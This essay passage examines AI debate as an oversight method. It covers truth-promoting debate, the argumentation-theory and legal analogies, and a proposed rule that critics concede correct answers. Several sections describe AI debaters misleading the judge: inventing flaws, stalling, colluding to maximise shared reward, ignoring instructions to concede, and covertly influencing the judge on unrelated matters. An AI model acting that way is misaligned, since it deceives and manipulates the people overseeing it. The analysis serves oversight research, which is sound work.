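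Evidence about plain critique matters most when comparing debate with its alternatives. Suppose a long debate is 70% accurate when the critic has the last word and 76% accurate when the proposer does. Giving the proposer the last word improves accuracy, but if a single critique is also 76% accurate and takes the judge a third of the time, a developer who only wants verdicts has no reason to hold the debate or adopt rules for it. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique did as well as a full debate when critics were free to agree with the proposer, which weakens the case for any rule about later speeches in such debates. The result may not apply to critics rewarded for winning.

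### What it means for a debate to promote truth

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally defines the purpose of debate. In its model, two debaters know the true state of the world. They choose answers to a question at the same time and then take turns arguing. The judge can run one check, such as looking at a single pixel, and then assigns zero-sum rewards. The answer with the higher reward becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the debate error.

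A debate is *ε*-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds *ε* when both debaters play optimally, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. If *ε* is zero, the debate is called truth-promoting. A weaker version limits only the average error. Both versions concern the outcome of the game, so a debate can promote truth even if neither debater has truth as its goal.

Kovařík and Carey applied the definition to a simple game in which each argument reveals one fact. The judge knows in advance how likely each fact is and updates correctly on what it sees, but ignores the possibility that a debater chose the facts to mislead. If each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, the debate is truth-promoting, because the honest side can reveal everything relevant by itself. If the answer depends on one more fact than each debater can reveal, the error can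 be as large as possible.

Suppose a safety claim is true only if ten independent conditions all hold, and each has an even chance of holding. Each debater may reveal two facts. When all ten conditions hold, the debater defending the claim reveals two of them, and its opponent reveals two irrelevant facts. The judge considers each of the other eight conditions as likely to fail as to hold, so it gives the claim a probability of 1/2^8, or about 0.4%, and the true answer loses.

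However, all ten conditions hold in only one case in 1,024. In every other case, the opponent can reveal a condition that fails, and the judge gets the answer right. The error is therefore 0.996 in the worst case but about 0.001 on average. A rule allowing each debater ten facts would remove the worst case, but it would barely change the average and would give the judge up to five times as much to read. Whether debate's purpose supports the rule depends on which version of the definition the designer adopts, and the phrase "true verdicts" does not specify which.

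A rule for the judge would solve this problem more simply. The judge should accept the claim unless the opponent reveals a failed condition, which puts the burden of proof on the opponent. This rule works here because the debaters know everything, so the opponent would reveal a failed condition if there were one. If the opponent could not find the failed condition, as in an obfuscated argument, the judge would accept a false claim.

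A dishonest debater can also stall. In one version of the game, it raises an apparent problem that the honest debater must use a turn to explain away, and repeats this until the judge runs out of patience. Banning stalling would serve the purpose of debate, but the ban would be hard to apply because a judge who could tell that an objection was only stalling would already know it had an answer.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test that designers can apply without knowing the right answers. If swapping the speaking order greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In the extreme case, every new argument reverses the judge's opinion and whoever speaks last wins. Passing the test is less informative. In the example with ten conditions, the order makes no difference, yet the judge is almost completely wrong when the claim is true.

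In the model, the judge can stop a debate once the debater who is behind can no longer win, and this rule is almost fully justified. Suppose the pieces of evidence are independent and each debater presents its strongest evidence first. Alice answers "yes", Bob answers "no", and the judge puts the odds at 16 to 1 in Alice's favour. Bob's last argument halved the odds, and he has two arguments left. Neither can be stronger than the last one, so he cannot bring the odds below 4 to 1, and stopping the debate would not change who wins. The rule saves time and needs no cooperation from the debaters. It also gives a debater who is behind a reason to present its strongest evidence early, as the calculation assumes.

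### Rules for the designer, the judge and the debaters

The stopping rule is easy to justify partly because the designer both wants true verdicts and decides when the debate ends. Kovařík and Carey distinguish the designer from the judge and from the person who chooses the question, although one person may fill all three roles. The designer sets the permitted answers, the form of the arguments, the stopping point and the rewards. Software can enforce some rules, such as a ban on repeating a sentence, but a judge has to enforce others, such as a ban on making an old point in new words.

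| Participant | Example of a rule | Reason to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Randomise the speaking order | The designer wants true verdicts |
| Judge | Check the disputed step before ruling | Finding the truth is the judge's task, and the designer can score its verdicts on questions with known answers |
| Debater | Do not invent quotations | An invented quotation costs the debater reward, if someone detects it |

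A debater rewarded for winning aims to win, while the system's purpose is to elicit the truth. In a truth-promoting debate where debaters choose their own answers, these goals align because each debater does best by giving a true answer. They diverge when the designer assigns a side or requires a critic to attack whatever the proposer writes.

Arguing for a false side can still help the judge. Suppose 70% of a proposer's answers are correct and a critic attacks all of them. The judge checks each objection, confirming a real flaw in 80% of the wrong answers and rejecting every objection to the correct ones. After a failed attack, the chance that the answer is correct rises from 70% to 92%. The judge learns this because the critic tried its hardest, even against correct answers.

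The benefit depends on the judge being able to tell true objections from false ones. If the critic's objections persuade the judge equally often whether or not they are true, the judge's reaction carries no information and the chance stays at 70%. A designer can therefore justify making a model argue for a false side by appealing to truth, but only if the judge responds differently to true and false objections.

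### Where a function comes from

Anyone who says that debate is "for" true verdicts assumes some account of what gives a thing its function. On one account, the designer's intention does. A chair is for sitting on because its maker meant people to sit on it, even if its owner uses it to hold a door open. By the same reasoning, AI debate is for true verdicts because its designers meant it to produce them.

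On another account, function depends on history. Neander (1991) argues in *Functions as Selected Effects* that the proper function of a biological trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive. Its thumping sound is a by-product. Some philosophers extend the idea to learning by trial and error, and one could also extend it to the training of AI models.

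The two accounts differ on whether a critic that wins by inventing flaws is malfunctioning. It is malfunctioning if its purpose is what the designer intended, but if its purpose comes from its training history, inventing flaws is what its attacks are for, since training strengthened them because they won votes.

A debate format's function can differ from the purpose its designers intend. Researchers tend to keep formats that do well in experiments, and most of those experiments use questions with known answers. This selection gives a format the function of producing accurate verdicts on checkable questions, while its designers intend it for questions that nobody can check directly.

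For a developer, the intended function is the standard for judging the system, and the selection history is a better guide to how the trained models will behave. Neither shows that anyone ought to follow a rule. A function gives reasons only to those who value the end it serves. For example, the function of a tapeworm's hooks is to hold on to the host's gut, but that gives the host no reason to help.

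### Rules for resolving disagreements

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst made one of the most developed attempts to derive rules for argument from a purpose. They summarise their theory, pragma-dialectics, in *Logic and Argumentation* (edited by van Benthem, van Eemeren and colleagues, 1996). The theory centres on an ideal exchange called a critical discussion, in which one person defends a standpoint and another doubts it. The exchange succeeds when the doubter accepts the standpoint or the defender withdraws it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst designed their rules to prevent obstacles at each stage of the discussion, and they regard the rules as necessary conditions for a critical discussion.

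*The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002), an essay on where such rules come from, lists all ten. For example, neither party may prevent the other from stating or doubting a standpoint. Anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it on request, and an attack must address the standpoint the other party actually advanced. The defender must retract the standpoint if the defence fails, and the other party must retract the doubt if it succeeds conclusively. *Conventional Validity of the Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Rules* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) treats fallacies as violations of these rules because they hinder or block a resolution "on the merits".

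Van Eemeren and Grootendorst set two tests for their rules. The first is that the rules work, which they try to show by matching each rule with the fallacies it prevents. The second is that the rules are acceptable to people who mainly want to settle a dispute. These tests correspond to two of the premises missing from the argument about AI debate, that the rule works and that the participant has a reason to follow it. The second test is much harder to apply to a debater trained to win rather than to settle the dispute.

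Neither test compares the rules with alternatives. *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006) objects that van Eemeren and Grootendorst never prove that their rules are the best way to reach their goal. If agreement were all that mattered, a mediator could secretly find out which party gives way more easily and pressure that one. The paper takes this example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman.

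*Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* mainly objects to making agreement the goal of discussion. Two people can agree on a falsehood, and disagreement is a problem chiefly because at least one of them must be wrong. Being right may also leave a person intellectually isolated, as it did Galileo. The paper proposes that discussion should aim at justified consensus, in which the parties ideally agree on the reasons as well as the conclusion.

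This objection does not apply to AI debate, because its stated purpose is already truth. Treating agreement as success is a real danger with AI models, though. When the consultants studied by Jiang and colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never noticed. But designers cannot simply borrow the ten rules, because debate has a different purpose. A critical discussion has no judge, so it can succeed only if somebody gives way, which makes the duty to retract essential. In a debate, the judge can settle the question even if both debaters maintain their positions to the end.

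*The Rabbit In The Hat* also restates the ten rules as rights, on the principle that if one party has a right, another has a duty. In AI debate, this helps identify who has to act. For instance, a proposer's right of reply requires the designer to provide the extra turn and the judge to wait for it before ruling, but it places no duty on the critic.

### Goodwin's objection

Goodwin (2007), in *Argument Has No Function*, rejects deriving the rules of argument from a purpose. Defenders of this approach, including van Eemeren, Grootendorst and the philosopher Douglas Walton, treat argument as part of a joint activity whose function is to achieve some social good, and derive the rules from what the activity needs to achieve it.

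Goodwin accepts that arguing is useful but objects that nobody has shown it regularly produces the good these theorists attribute to it. One study found that people argued for the sake of arguing and to maintain their relationships. Another found that teenage debaters used arguments to explore the limits of acceptable behaviour. In ordinary experience, the most obvious effect of arguing is to make people angry. Argument might even help the powerful stay in power, since they have the education to win and can tell the losers that the contest was fair.

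Goodwin argues that even if people agreed on debate's function, that function would not bind the participants. If an activity does some good, people who design institutions have a prudent reason to encourage it, but the participants don't automatically have a reason to pursue that good. For example, some economists hold that individual greed creates general wealth. If they are right, policymakers should make use of greed, but nobody has a duty to be greedy.

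A function also does not single out one set of rules, because different arrangements can achieve the same end. Every society has to raise its children, but the duty can fall on parents, elders or trained specialists. Likewise, somebody has to defend an argument against objections, but it need not be the person who made it. A theorist may reply that one arrangement works best, to which Goodwin answers, "Fine! But show me." Plain critique is one alternative to debate, and the experiments comparing the two are an attempt to provide evidence of which works better.

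Patterson (2011), in *Functionalism, Normativity and the Concept of Argumentation*, replies that the purpose of argument differs from people's motives for arguing and from the effects of particular arguments. A mechanic may use a wrench as a hammer, perhaps out of laziness or superstition, but wrenches are still for turning fasteners. If the mechanic mangles some metal this way, we can criticise the choice of tool by appealing to that purpose. Patterson thinks a patient who used a poetry slam to decide on a risky treatment would deserve similar criticism.

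Patterson holds that the function of argument is to bring people's beliefs closer together through reasons, much as travellers might correct their maps by comparing them. On this view, the rules of argument are the good practice that earlier arguers accumulated. Patterson presents this as an outline and admits that it does not answer Goodwin's demand for evidence.

The criticism in the wrench example works because the mechanic already wants to straighten the metal. It doesn't apply to an AI critic that is rewarded for winning and misleads the judge, because misleading the judge is a good way to achieve the critic's own aim.

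AI debate is in some ways an easier case than ordinary argument. Its designers can state its purpose instead of having to discover it, and they can measure how well a format achieves that purpose, at least on questions with known answers. Goodwin notes that people need a lot of pressure to follow the rules of an established form of argument. Parents in custody mediation, for example, attend under court order, face penalties for refusing, and have a mediator who keeps intervening. Because designers of AI debate control the debaters' rewards, they can build such pressure into training, but only against behaviour that the judge or a program can detect.

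In Goodwin's own account, arguers create many of their obligations as they talk. A speaker who wants a reluctant listener to take a claim seriously may undertake to prove it, which gives the listener a reason to respond and commits the speaker to arguing well. Similarly, a critic that names the exact input on which a program fails exposes itself to refutation, so its objection deserves more attention. A designer could encourage specific objections by telling the judge to disregard those that contain nothing checkable, but the judge might then miss real flaws that are hard to describe precisely.

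### The comparison with courts

Lawyers have long faced a similar question about whether a contest's purpose justifies what the contestants do. In an adversarial trial, lawyers for each side find evidence and present opposing cases to a judge or jury, whereas the judge leads the investigation in an inquisitorial trial.

The philosopher David Luban examined a common defence of things lawyers do that would be wrong outside a courtroom, such as discrediting a witness they know is truthful. According to Luban, this defence justifies the act by a professional duty, the duty by the lawyer's role, the role by the needs of the adversary system, and the system by the good it does. The act is therefore no better justified than the system.

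Luban argued that nobody had shown adversarial trials to be better than inquisitorial ones at finding the truth. He thought the adversary system was justified only pragmatically, because it was not clearly worse than the alternatives and would be hard to replace, and that this was too weak to excuse serious wrongs. He made an exception for criminal defence, where determined advocacy also protects people from the power of the state.

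The pragmatic justification is even weaker for AI debate, because a developer can replace a debate with a single critique by changing a few lines of code, whereas replacing a country's courts would take decades. The exception for criminal defence is also a reason to be wary of copying court rules. Some of those rules protect the accused instead of helping the court find the truth, and an AI debater may not need that protection.

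In a 1998 theoretical model, the economist Hyun Song Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties. The adversarial procedure did better, even when the lone investigator was as well informed, on average, as the parties, because the arbitrator who heard both parties could allocate the burden of proof between them.

An invented dispute shows how this can work. A claimant and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right. Each presents any proof that helps its own side and hides any that helps the other. A claimant in the right can prove it 80% of the time, and a defendant in the right can prove it 40% of the time. If neither offers proof, the arbitrator rules against the claimant, because a claimant in the right would probably have had some. Claimants in the right then win 80% of the time and defendants in the right always win, so the arbitrator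 is 90% accurate. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, has to guess in the remaining cases and is 80% accurate.

If both parties could prove a true case 60% of the time, the adversarial procedure would also be 80% accurate. Its advantage in this example comes entirely from the parties' unequal access to proof. Two copies of the same model may know the same things but can still have unequal tasks. For example, a critic can prove a program wrong with one failing input, but no single successful input proves it right. This supports a rule that the judge accepts a program unless the critic demonstrates a fault, provided that critics usually find existing faults.

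In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues published an experiment comparing inquisitorial and adversarial procedures. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more when only one party knew about a damaging fact, while the adversarial procedure revealed more when the other party had some clue to it. Opponents are most useful when they know enough to ask the right question, so a rule that lets debaters question each other may do little for a debater who has no idea where the flaw is.

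### A rule that critics must concede correct answers

The argument from purpose is easiest to assess on a single rule, such as one requiring a critic to concede whenever the proposer's answer is correct. This rule resembles the pragma-dialectical duty to retract one's doubt after a conclusive defence. Its connection with truth seems obvious, since a false objection to a correct answer can mislead the judge.

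A critic that conceded every correct answer and objected to every wrong one would reveal which answers were correct, and the judge could copy its verdicts. But no critic always knows which answers are correct, so it can only concede when it believes an answer is correct. When it wrongly concedes, the judge hears no objection.

The alternative is to let the critic attack everything and have the judge check its objections. In the earlier example, a failed attack raised the chance that an answer was correct to 92%. A critic with the same ability that conceded whenever it found no flaw would have given the judge the same information. So if the judge can check objections reliably, a duty to concede saves time but adds no information. If the judge can't, the duty would prevent harm, but the judge also can't tell whether the critic is following it. A second debate could address whether the critic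 argued fairly, but Kovařík and Carey warn that this debate may be harder to judge than the original question.

Another difficulty is that a critic may have its own reasons not to concede. In a 1962 textbook, James Johnson advised people to admit their mistakes because nobody loses face by doing so. *The Rabbit In The Hat* argues that people do lose face, which is why they dislike admitting mistakes. Similarly, a critic in a zero-sum game gets nothing if it concedes and the judge accepts the answer. When Kenton and colleagues instructed critics to confirm correct solutions, the rewards eventually overrode the instruction.

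A designer could reward critics for conceding. Suppose a successful objection earns the critic 1, an unsuccessful one earns nothing, and false objections succeed 30% of the time while true ones succeed 80% of the time. If a concession earns 0.5, a critic that knows the truth will concede correct answers and attack wrong ones. A critic that is unsure will concede when it is more than 60% confident that the answer is correct. If false objections succeeded as often as true ones, no reward for conceding could give critics a reason to treat correct and wrong answers differently.

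Rewarding the critic for conceding also means that the proposer's and critic's rewards are no longer fully opposed. When the critic concedes, the proposer receives 1 and the critic 0.5, a total of 1.5. When the critic objects, their rewards total 1. If one model plays both roles and learns to maximise the total, it will do best by conceding everything, including wrong answers. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters opposing rewards to prevent this kind of cooperation.

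Whether the rule is justified therefore depends on how the developer uses the critic. When a critic that has not been trained to win checks an answer, an instruction to concede is easy to add and probably helps, because the critic gains nothing by objecting. In adversarial training, the critic is likely to gradually stop following the instruction. Limits that software can enforce, such as a maximum length, are more likely to keep working, as are penalties for objections that fail a reliable check.

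### What a correct verdict leaves open

A rule can matter even if it makes no difference to the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that many arguments can support the same correct verdict. A debater can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. It can use this freedom to pursue a second aim while still winning honestly.

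For example, a judge might have to decide whether a drug trial was too small to support its conclusion. If it was, a debater could show this with a statistical calculation or by comparing it with a larger trial of a rival company's drug. Both arguments would lead to the right verdict, but the comparison might also give the judge a favourable impression of the rival drug, which nobody had asked the judge to assess.

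Holland and colleagues analysed this possibility mathematically in a version of doubly-efficient debate. The protocol tolerates small inaccuracies in the debater's claims, so a debater can tilt many of them slightly without losing. Each tilt reveals little about the unrelated matter, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which gives the judge more work. Their analysis doesn't show how often trained models would behave this way.

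A developer who cared only about correct verdicts would have no reason to adopt that remedy, because the verdicts can be correct without it. The developer would need another aim to justify it, such as keeping debaters from influencing the judge on matters outside the question, and must then decide how much of the judge's time that protection is worth.
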